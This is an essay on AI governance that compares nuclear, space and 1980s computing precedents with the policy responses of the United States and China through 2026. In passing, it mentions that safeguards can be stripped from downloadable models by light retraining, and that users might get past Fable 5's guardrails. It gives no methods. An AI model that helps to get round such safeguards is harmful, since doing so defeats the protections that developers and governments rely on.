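Supporters of an agreement can point out that training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised processors, much as making a bomb takes enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call this the one fortunate similarity, and say that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. Satellites can also find large data centres, as they once found missile silos. But while a silo has one purpose, a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its machines are designing medicines or planning cyber-attacks. Counting chips could therefore support a limit on the size of AI projects more easily than a ban on a particular use.

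Vaynman and Volpe instead propose deliberately making military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, they write, both superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos while the space rockets stood above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. A small "cartel" of leading states and companies could do something similar for AI by requiring military systems to run on separate hardware or carry a technical mark.

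This is an ingenious use of the precedent, but the missiles went underground because they were more likely to survive there, and the visible difference was a side effect. A mark on a military AI system would have no such benefit for its owner, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave it off. Separate hardware is more promising, since armed forces already want to keep their systems away from public networks. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on the same principle, that an activity should be suspicious if nobody has an innocent reason for it, but it is hard to name such an activity in AI.

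### Models that anyone can download

Moving a nuclear weapon or a reactor across a border is a large operation that spies can notice, but a published AI model can be on thousands of computers within hours. Klyman and Piliero stress that people can remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little further, and that in 2024 many models one generation behind the best were free to download. A non-proliferation treaty for AI would have to stop a model from being published, because nobody could recall it afterwards.

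Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what states do with AI instead. Their favourite model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which required American and Soviet ships to keep their distance and give warning of dangerous manoeuvres. It did not restrict any ships or weapons, so it did not go out of date as navies changed. Governments could similarly promise to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of a large training run. Klyman and Piliero also cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

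Within about three years, American officials accused China of breaking the hacking promise, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention. The naval agreement held up better, probably because each captain could see at once whether the other ship was obeying it. A promise about incidents and training runs would fall between these cases, because the other side would notice some accidents without being told, but not all of them.

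Rules on conduct would also do little about terrorists, whom Fearon considers a bigger danger than rival states in this field. He thinks Washington and Beijing might cooperate to keep AI from helping individuals make biological weapons, as the superpowers did to limit the spread of the bomb. He concedes that this would be harder, because the same research has enormous medical benefits. Ferguson demands that companies stop releasing their most advanced models, which would address the danger more directly but would also deny those models to everyone else.

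### No explosion to detect

A nuclear test is easy to recognise. The Soviet test of 1949 left traces in the air, and the 1963 test ban worked because countries could detect above-ground explosions from far away. The American and Soviet governments also knew roughly what a successful test meant. AI development has no comparable event, and experts disagree about which abilities would count as AGI.

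Sarah Kreps, whose paper opens the collection, thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. Governments may panic or miscalculate while nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster, more open race could be safer than a longer, less transparent one. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. The early Cold War supports only part of Kreps's argument. American fears of Soviet missiles subsided once satellites showed how few there were, but a faster arms race would not have provided that information. Governments could try to get similar information about rivals' AI without speeding up the race.

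The lack of an explosion also matters for politics. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear controls were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe first. But even Hiroshima did not produce agreement in 1946, and the first real treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis. A first AI disaster might likewise fail to bring governments together.

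### Who would sign for the companies

Governments built and owned the bomb, so a government could sign a treaty and carry it out. An AI treaty would also have to cover companies, which produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 while governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. As a precedent, they cite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their own firms, though officials would need to know what those firms are building.

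Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join a cartel willingly if membership brings government contracts or access to markets. That may be true of today's leading companies, which would also welcome rules that kept out new competitors. It is less likely to be true of a company whose main selling point is publishing its models for anyone to use. An arrangement between the presidents of the United States and China would not change that company's business unless one of them forced it to.

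### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice that autumn. In late September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The obvious precedent is the 1963 direct link between Washington and Moscow, which also limited no weapons and only made it easier to talk in a crisis.

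They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Euronews' headline gives their public positions: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose their own targets would satisfy the second version but break the first.

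Neither government included Bessent's agreement in its written statements after the talks. China said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even a written version would be hard to check, because a person's approval of a strike leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Still, both countries may want to keep the pledge, since neither gains from a war that its own machines start by mistake.

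The United States kept competing with China during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the competition did not affect the military agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Strategist had doubted that Washington could combine cooperation with restrictions aimed at China. In November it did both, but the result was a spoken promise, which is much easier to reach than a treaty.

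The roles have partly changed since 1946, when the country with the lead proposed international control and the country behind refused. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation. Ferguson had predicted that China would have reason to want talks while it was behind. Xi's position fits that prediction, although a country risks little by asking for cooperation when the other side is likely to refuse. The two presidents were next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

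## How governments responded to advances in AI itself

Governments have reacted to advances in AI at least three times. In the 1980s the United States, Britain and the European Community set up research programmes after Japan announced a plan to build intelligent computers. In 2017 China published a national AI plan two months after a Google program beat the world's best Go player. In 2026 American officials intervened because new models had become dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. Using these episodes as precedents doesn't require comparing AI to a bomb or a satellite, although the AI of the 1980s had little in common with today's.

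### Japan's plan for a thinking computer

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in the autumn of 1981. Work began in 1982 and lasted ten years. According to Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the ministry coordinated the country's computer companies, which hoped to leapfrog the West with new hardware and with software that could work out what a user wanted and do it. They based the software on Prolog, a European programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The project had no military sponsor and did not plan to make products for sale.

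The alarm abroad owed much to Japan's success in other industries. American companies had stopped making the most common type of memory chip, and bestselling books warned of Japanese dominance (Frey, 2025, *How America outcompeted Japan*). In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to dominate AI too. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. That April a congressional aide, Anthony Battista, reminded the head of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, of what Japan had done to American carmakers. DARPA was asking for $50 million to start an AI programme, and Battista urged it to spend much more.

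Japan had only a plan in 1981, so foreign governments had to judge whether its approach would work. Sputnik, by contrast, was already in orbit when it alarmed Americans.

### How DARPA used the alarm

The main American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) recounts its history. DARPA commissioned the book, argued with the historians over who would control their findings, and withdrew funding before they finished. Roland completed it anyway, which makes its judgments more credible than those of most official histories.

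Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested the programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, just as Japan was unveiling its project. He wanted it because he thought the government had severely underfunded computer research since the mid-1970s, and that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. But his first written proposal, in September 1982, used Japanese competition to justify spending about $700 million over six years. In the next draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat.

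Congress was more worried about Japan, so DARPA's leaders returned to the argument about Japanese competition. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that they still "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said he had made the trip to gather material for this argument. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

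Intelligence analysts who overestimated Soviet missiles had little evidence to go on, but Cooper had looked at the evidence and did not believe in the Japanese threat. He used it to get money anyway, which makes this a clear case of threat inflation. Some others who raised the alarm were sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, feared that Japan would bring American ideas to market first, and he wrote to the heads of computer companies to warn them.

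Cooper's need to persuade Congress also changed the programme. Kahn had wanted to fund general research and see what came of it. Cooper insisted on promising the armed forces specific products, so DARPA offered the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a battle management system. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel doubted that AI was ready for this. One of them, the software engineer Frederick Brooks, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve. He recommended small, powerful computers instead, which the market was already improving. But the panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

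### What the money bought

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years and did not achieve machine intelligence. The two technologies that had seemed most promising, expert systems and computer vision, did worst. Expert systems are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general version that could serve any field, but the researchers could not build one. The failure of computer vision helped end the army's self-driving vehicle project. DARPA also cancelled the pilot's assistant, though some of its parts proved useful.

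Other work, including speech recognition and programs for processing ordinary language, met or beat the goals set in 1983. The navy received and used two planning systems. By some accounts, software for loading and moving military supplies in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. DARPA also supported computers with many processors working at once, which were fast but hard to program.

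Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these years. They credit many companies and programmes, and add that Japan was heading in the wrong direction before the United States responded. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, that it was too early for many of the goals. That is probably right, in which case neither more money nor more alarm would have produced thinking machines by 1993. In the late 1980s DARPA quietly shifted the programme towards fast scientific computing, and Congress never asked what had happened to the original promise.

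American companies also organised a response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of industry leaders in Orlando, Florida. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competitors paid for joint research and the companies that funded a project got exclusive use of its patents for three years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the government had only recently pursued both under antitrust law. In 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of such ventures, which may have mattered more than any machine MCC designed. By 1991 companies had registered more than 170 of these ventures.

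Britain launched the Alvey Programme in 1983, and the European Commission launched ESPRIT the next year. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, thinks both resulted directly from the conference where Japan presented its plans. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he writes that European companies and universities had little contact with each other before then, even within one country. Government delegations came home believing that Japan might come to lead the world in computers and had a better way of organising industrial research. Japan did not take the lead, but European governments copied its method, and joint projects between companies and universities became their normal way of funding applied research. Treleaven worked in these programmes himself and was writing an evaluation of the Japanese project, so he had some reason to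 be generous.

Assessments of Alvey are less favourable. Its director, Brian Oakley, says in *Look Back in Alvey* that it improved cooperation and trained skilled people but led to few successful products. He blames high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing in the results. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, blames how the government made decisions. Ministers and officials knew little about the technology and let industry write the policy, which large defence and telecommunications firms shaped to suit themselves. A government that relies on AI companies for its understanding of AI risks letting them shape policy in the same way.

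| Programme | Money | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $400 million over ten years | Missed many of its goals; trained hundreds or thousands of engineers |
| Strategic Computing (US) | $1 billion extra over ten years | No machine intelligence; progress in speech recognition, planning software and parallel computers |
| MCC (American companies) | About $300 million over eight years | Joint research among competitors |
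| Alvey (Britain) | £350 million over five years | Closer ties between industry and universities; few products |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | About 750 million ECU in its first phase, matched by participants | Research links across borders |

The Japanese project ended in June 1992. According to a New York Times report that Watkins reproduces, the ministry offered its software free to anyone, including foreigners, because Japan's own computer companies did not want it. The industry had changed direction since 1982, while the project had stuck to its plan. Kazuhiro Fuchi, its director, said that critics who had once called the project too reckless now complained that it had failed to reach such grand goals.

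Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls this the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economic power, and draws lessons from it for the rivalry with China. Frey makes the same comparison and thinks the mood in Washington today is much like that of the 1980s. But fear of China may be better founded than fear of Japan was. Japan was an ally, its project was civilian, and its technical approach failed, whereas Chinese companies are already close behind the American leaders. The episode better supports the narrower lesson that governments should find out whether a rival's method works before reacting to its budget or ambitions. Cooper and Kahn did find out, but what they told Congress differed from what they had found.

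### Did AlphaGo cause China's plan?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, at Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of his defeat. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to catch up with the United States by 2020 and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Three days later, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment".

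The investor Kai-Fu Lee points out in his book *AI Superpowers* that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. Many people have since treated Ke's defeat as the cause of the plan, but the evidence usually given is weaker than the claim. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in its ambitions, which is much less than saying they caused the plan.

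The timing makes it very unlikely that Ke's defeat started the work. Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the plan, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*. Eight weeks would have been very little time for them to agree on a long document covering everything from farming to war. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, called the plan "much-anticipated" when it came out. Wan Gang, the science minister, had told reporters in March 2017, two months before Ke's match, that a national AI plan was on its way. The State Council had also listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

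The 2016 Go match is more likely to have prompted China's AI strategy, because it left enough time for drafting. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, explains in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* that the match interested soldiers because a program that had mastered a game of strategy suggested that AI might one day help to command forces in war. The same article names the three AI reports that the Obama administration released later in 2016 as a second prompt. If that is right, American strategy papers helped to prompt a Chinese one, and governments that publish such papers to spur their own officials should expect rivals to read them too.

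Bureaucratic interests also played a part. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue that the science ministry drove the plan. The ministry had been losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office and tied AI to almost every other science programme. Like Kahn at DARPA, these officials already knew what they wanted to do before the shock. AlphaGo probably made their superiors more willing to listen, which would explain what the two professors said.

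### What the 2017 plan got right

The plan acknowledged that China had produced no major original results in AI, that its research institutions had little influence abroad, and that the country lagged in high-performance chips. The warning about chips was especially accurate. Eight years later, DeepSeek's founder still named access to such chips as the biggest problem.

The drafters were less successful at picking methods. Kania lists the kinds of AI they favoured, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired AI and machine learning on quantum computers. Her list omits large language models, which brought the next great advance. It would have been hard to include them in July 2017, and the drafters limited the harm from this omission by backing many approaches at once, whereas Japan had committed to one.

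Rogier Creemers, in the same collection, compared the document to a letter to Santa because it listed many wishes but gave little idea of how to fulfil them except by spending money. He thought some passages were there only to soothe rival departments, but he still expected Beijing to put real resources into the plan. He also warned foreigners against reading it mainly as a bid for world domination, since the government was concerned with the cost of health care for an ageing population, city transport and the conduct of civil servants. But the plan did have a military side, and called for civilian and military users to share advances.

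The plan's effect is hard to judge. Triolo and Webster predicted that Chinese companies would be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but that a government plan might not be the reason. By Lee's count, Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, even though the plan was in force for only five months of that year.

The plan covered the economy, public services, policing and defence, and came closer to a strategic reassessment than any of the programmes of the 1980s. It was not quite one, because its drafters asked how AI could serve China's existing goals and did not reconsider the goals themselves. Creemers places the plan within an older habit of central planning, in which the party leadership defines the country's main problem and officials then look for ways to solve it.

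### Washington in 2026

The first restriction of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which limited who could use Mythos when it announced it in April. In June President Trump issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, and OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. In October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

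The strongest intervention came within days of Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had guardrails meant to prevent misuse. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on accounts from anonymous officials, describes what followed.

1. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users might be able to get round the guardrails. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked it for its views.
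2. Officials including Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in several tense calls to withdraw the model voluntarily.
3. On Friday morning Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Bessent, Cairncross and others to decide what to do.
4. That day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, its more restricted model.

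The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Officials had used an export law, but the effect was a recall inside the United States. Export controls, which suit goods that cross a border at a known moment, fit badly with a service that millions of people use over the internet.

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*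 (2026). By the end of June, critics were attacking the abrupt change of policy towards both Anthropic and OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*).

According to Addington (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and Fable 5 was back in public use on 1 July. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. The extra safeguards suggest that officials had found a real weakness. But if Cody is right, withdrawing two models did little to limit access to the ability.

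### A strategy that was due, and a warning about codes

In August the White House published its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which lists AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, and space as its three priorities for military superiority. Congress requires such a document after every National Security Strategy, and the last came out in 2025, so this one is routine rather than a response to the events of June. Lettow found routine strategies of this kind unimpressive, but Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, considers this one a departure from the 2025 strategy it is supposed to support.

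The August strategy's list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies are strongest in these models. Stan (2026) noted the omission in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, and also that the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

According to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*, the list now includes post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. This addition soon looked well chosen, because on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld the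 methods and the names of the codes. The newer post-quantum standards were not affected. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), British officials, whom the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate danger to the public.

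None of these American measures amounts to a strategic reassessment. The June order set up a procedure for looking at new models, the export controls dealt with one company's guardrails, and the National Security Agency's warning dealt with one set of codes. The August strategy covered much more ground, but it implemented an approach the president had already chosen. The June memorandum is the hardest to classify, because such papers can set policy for the whole government, as the one Sullivan announced in 2024 was meant to do. But if it had settled the larger question of strategy, the science office would probably not have owed a plan in August, and Trump would have had less need of a task force on "super intelligence".

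There is a case for measures aimed at one problem, since officials who know that a code is weak should replace it without waiting for a review of the whole strategy. But each measure rests on assumptions that nobody has examined together. In June officials treated foreign access as the main danger and cut off even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The danger in December was weaknesses in the codes themselves, which researchers in any country might also find.

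### How fast, and how accurate

| Response | Prompt | Time taken | Judgment of the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, December 1983 | Japan's announcement, autumn 1981 | About two years | Congress greatly overrated Japan's project; DARPA's leaders did not |
| Alvey, 1983, and ESPRIT, 1984 | The same | Two to three years | Overrated the project, but learned from how Japan organised research |
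| China's AI plan, July 2017 | AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 16 months | Right about AI's importance and China's lack of chips; missed language models |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Release of Fable 5 | Three days | Probably right about a weakness in the guardrails; wrong about the remedy |
| Warning on codes, December 2026 | Discoveries by two companies' models | Not public | Confirmed by British officials |

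Governments now act much faster than they did in the 1980s, partly because they have less choice. They have time to decide how to respond to another country's ten-year research plan, but people can start misusing a new model the day it is released. The intervals in the table are not strictly comparable, because Congress has to fund a research programme, while officials can issue an export order by letter.

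Governments that took longer to respond did not judge the advances more accurately. Congress had two years to learn that Japan's approach was doubtful, but the people who could have explained this wanted Congress to fund them. Chinese officials judged AlphaGo more accurately, perhaps because they did not have to rely on anyone's description of it. Its games were public, and any strong player could see that it had won fairly.

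The two American cases of 2026 differ mainly in what officials knew before they acted. In June, one company warned them about another's product, and they had about a day to weigh the warning. With the codes, the companies told the government before the public, specialists could check the mathematics, and a replacement already existed because people had spent years preparing for quantum computers. The government had therefore prepared for the possibility that the codes would prove weak, though it had not foreseen that AI would find the weaknesses.

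## What the precedents share and where AI differs

The episodes so far differ in kind. NSC-68 and Solarium were strategic reassessments, the Manhattan Project was a crash programme, and the arms treaties took decades of negotiation. The table compares these episodes and three responses to AI itself, using the four questions set at the start.

| Case | What set it off | What it changed | What people carry over to AI | What does not carry over |
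|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Fear of a German bomb | Produced the first atomic bombs | A state crash programme | A clear finish; a government that owns the technology |
| NSC-68, 1950 | The Soviet atomic test and the hydrogen bomb decision | Little before Korea; afterwards, how the government spent the rearmament money | Alarm and strategy | A single state rival with one dated threat |
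| Solarium, 1953 | A new president who disagreed with his secretary of state | Ended rollback as a serious option | Method | An expert president whose own officials carry out the strategy |
| Response to Sputnik, 1957–58 | A Soviet satellite | New agencies, student loans, more missiles | Alarm and institutions | A field in which only governments would spend |
| Arms control, 1946–91 | Hiroshima, then the Cuban missile crisis | Limits on tests and launchers, later cuts | Restraint and institutions | Weapons that satellites can count |
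| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Japan's plan for intelligent computers | An extra $1 billion for research | A warning about alarm | A rival that was an ally and had picked a poor method |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Probably AlphaGo's win in 2016 | National targets for 2020 and 2030 | The idea that a public defeat can rouse a government | Central planning |
| Washington's measures, 2026 | Models that can find serious software flaws | Early access to models; a short-lived export order | Too recent to judge | Too recent to judge |

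### How often the rival was really ahead

In five of these cases, a government feared that a rival was ahead or soon would be. Only Chinese officials in 2017 were plainly right about their rival's lead. Americans in 1957 were right that the Soviet Union led in heavy rockets but wrong that it led in missiles. In the other three cases, Germany was far from building a bomb, Japan had chosen the wrong technical path, and the Soviet Union in 1950 had ended the American nuclear monopoly but still had far fewer weapons.

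Governments also underestimated their rivals, usually before they overestimated them. American experts did not expect a Soviet atomic bomb before 1952, and they underrated Soviet rocket engineers until Sputnik was in orbit. After Sputnik, they credited Moscow with hundreds of missiles that it never built. Investors made a similar shift in 2025, first ignoring DeepSeek and then selling off American technology shares. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are famous partly because they caused alarm. Still, they suggest that estimates made in the months after a surprise deserve more suspicion than usual.

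Most of the ideas came before the shock that made them popular. The Gaither panel started work six months before Sputnik, Robert Kahn wanted more money for computing research whatever Japan did, and China's science ministry was already preparing an AI plan when Ke Jie lost. NSC-68 came after the Soviet test but before the Korean War, which led to its funding. Officials therefore seem to respond to a shock by choosing among plans they already have.

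Programs usually won funding only after a visible event that somebody in power could use to argue for it. Nitze used the Korean War this way, and DARPA used Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The Genesis Mission has been promoted with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, but no similar event has supported it, and Congress has offered much less money than the White House wanted.

With AI, however, lack of money is seldom the obstacle. CSIS estimates that 2025 investment in AI infrastructure was $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, far more than most countries spend on national security. An AI shock is more likely to prompt governments to use legal powers than to release funds. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took only three days to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's new models.

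### What scholars have found about AI analogies

Researchers now study the comparisons people use to describe AI. According to Making Science Public (2025), dozens of papers on AI metaphors appeared in little more than a year.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons for AI. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Only a few concern national strategy. A policymaker who thinks of AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will notice state rivalry and proliferation, while one who thinks of it as a new electricity will notice how it spreads through industry and who gains. The same model can fit both descriptions, so the choice of comparison often decides which ministry is responsible for it.

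The survey also describes a 2011 study in which the choice of metaphor affected the policies people favoured. Those who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. But law enforcement remained more popular in both groups. A metaphor may have more influence once an organisation depends on it. The American armed forces came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and this helped the case for a separate Cyber Command.

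A historical precedent can be wrong, because it usually implies a factual claim. Anyone who treats Anthropic's lead with Mythos as a second atomic monopoly, for example, is predicting that rivals will need years to catch up, and that prediction can turn out false. The Institute for Law & AI survey holds that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is fair for a phrase like "black box", which doesn't imply such a claim.

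Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 English-language articles and reports, looking only at the nuclear comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then followed up the references in the works she found. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, examine a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. She excluded proposals to extend existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

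Some of the 43 works study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failure of the Baruch Plan, to learn how people first try to control a dangerous technology. Others adapt strategic ideas such as deterrence. Many propose international agencies or agreements, most often a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The newest group covers domestic regulation and draws on nuclear power, aviation and other risky industries.

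Writers who study the same events don't always agree about them, and Hatz gives secrecy as an example. Katja Grace found that Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind any secret AI project, so nobody should plan to leave the safety work until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy itself could damage deliberation inside organisations and trust between countries.

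Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Serious officials once proposed international ownership of uranium mines, so a similar scheme for chips can't be dismissed as unthinkable.

This finding is less surprising because she excluded works without recommendations, which left out some of the people most likely to consider the comparison useless. The argument is also flawed, because if a good fit provides a model and a poor fit provides a warning, no comparison can fail. A warning should count only when it is clear why the earlier attempt failed and the same cause is present now. The Baruch Plan meets that standard. Moscow refused terms that would have made its inferiority permanent,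 and Beijing would have the same reason to refuse a permanent limit on its chips.

### Private owners and many uses

The works Hatz reviewed list largely the same differences between AI and nuclear technology, most of which also came up in the earlier cases. These differences don't all weaken the case for the same kinds of borrowing from the precedents.

Private ownership of AI makes the strategies in these precedents especially hard to reuse, because a president must persuade, pay or compel companies that have their own plans. It also makes the precedents for restraint harder to apply, since a treaty binds companies only if their governments make them comply. The team-based method is easier to reuse, provided that the teams include people who know what the companies are doing.

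Private ownership makes some institutions a better fit for AI. American electricity companies run nuclear power stations under government rules, and the newest group in Hatz's review builds on that experience. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require a developer to show in advance that its risks stay below a set threshold. Others would make developers insure against large accidents or report near misses. None of these ideas depends on China resembling the Soviet Union. But engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands a frontier model, so a regulator could set a threshold without being able to tell whether a company had met it.

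AI is a general-purpose technology, so precedents about weapons apply to only part of it. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, though a contest in military AI could be one. Denying AI to other countries or banning it by treaty would sacrifice far more than the nuclear equivalent did. Agreements on narrow military uses are still possible, and Hatz cites proposals to limit only abilities that both sides want limited and can verify.

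Alarm also persists when it is about a specific ability. Governments had to treat the weaknesses that AI models found in internet codes as a security problem, even though the same models can do many harmless things.

### Gradual progress and speed

The White House's AI Action Plan says America must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that AI has no endpoint comparable to planting a flag on the Moon, and that advancing faster can help the competitor behind. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed others that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

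If they are right, a government can learn little from the alarm over any one release about who will be ahead in a year, and a crash programme to "acquire" AGI has no natural end. NSC-68's method of naming a capability and a date can still be useful. A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) made a start by considering what AI systems can do rather than their benchmark scores. It would watch for systems that automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or shape military outcomes. A government could decide beforehand how to respond when each arrives.

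Progress might stop being gradual if AI began to improve itself quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would give anyone a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would still limit the speed of progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility more seriously because AI coding agents already do much of the work of building AI. Both the physical limits and the automation of research are real, but nobody has yet shown which matters more, so a strategy that depends on either answer is risky.

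The speed of AI development is the biggest obstacle to copying earlier examples of restraint. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first test ban. An essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt and that AGI strategists will not. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, a century's technological progress could happen in a decade. Scholars also have trouble keeping up. Hatz finds that early works concentrated on the 1940s and later ones on treaties and regulation, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

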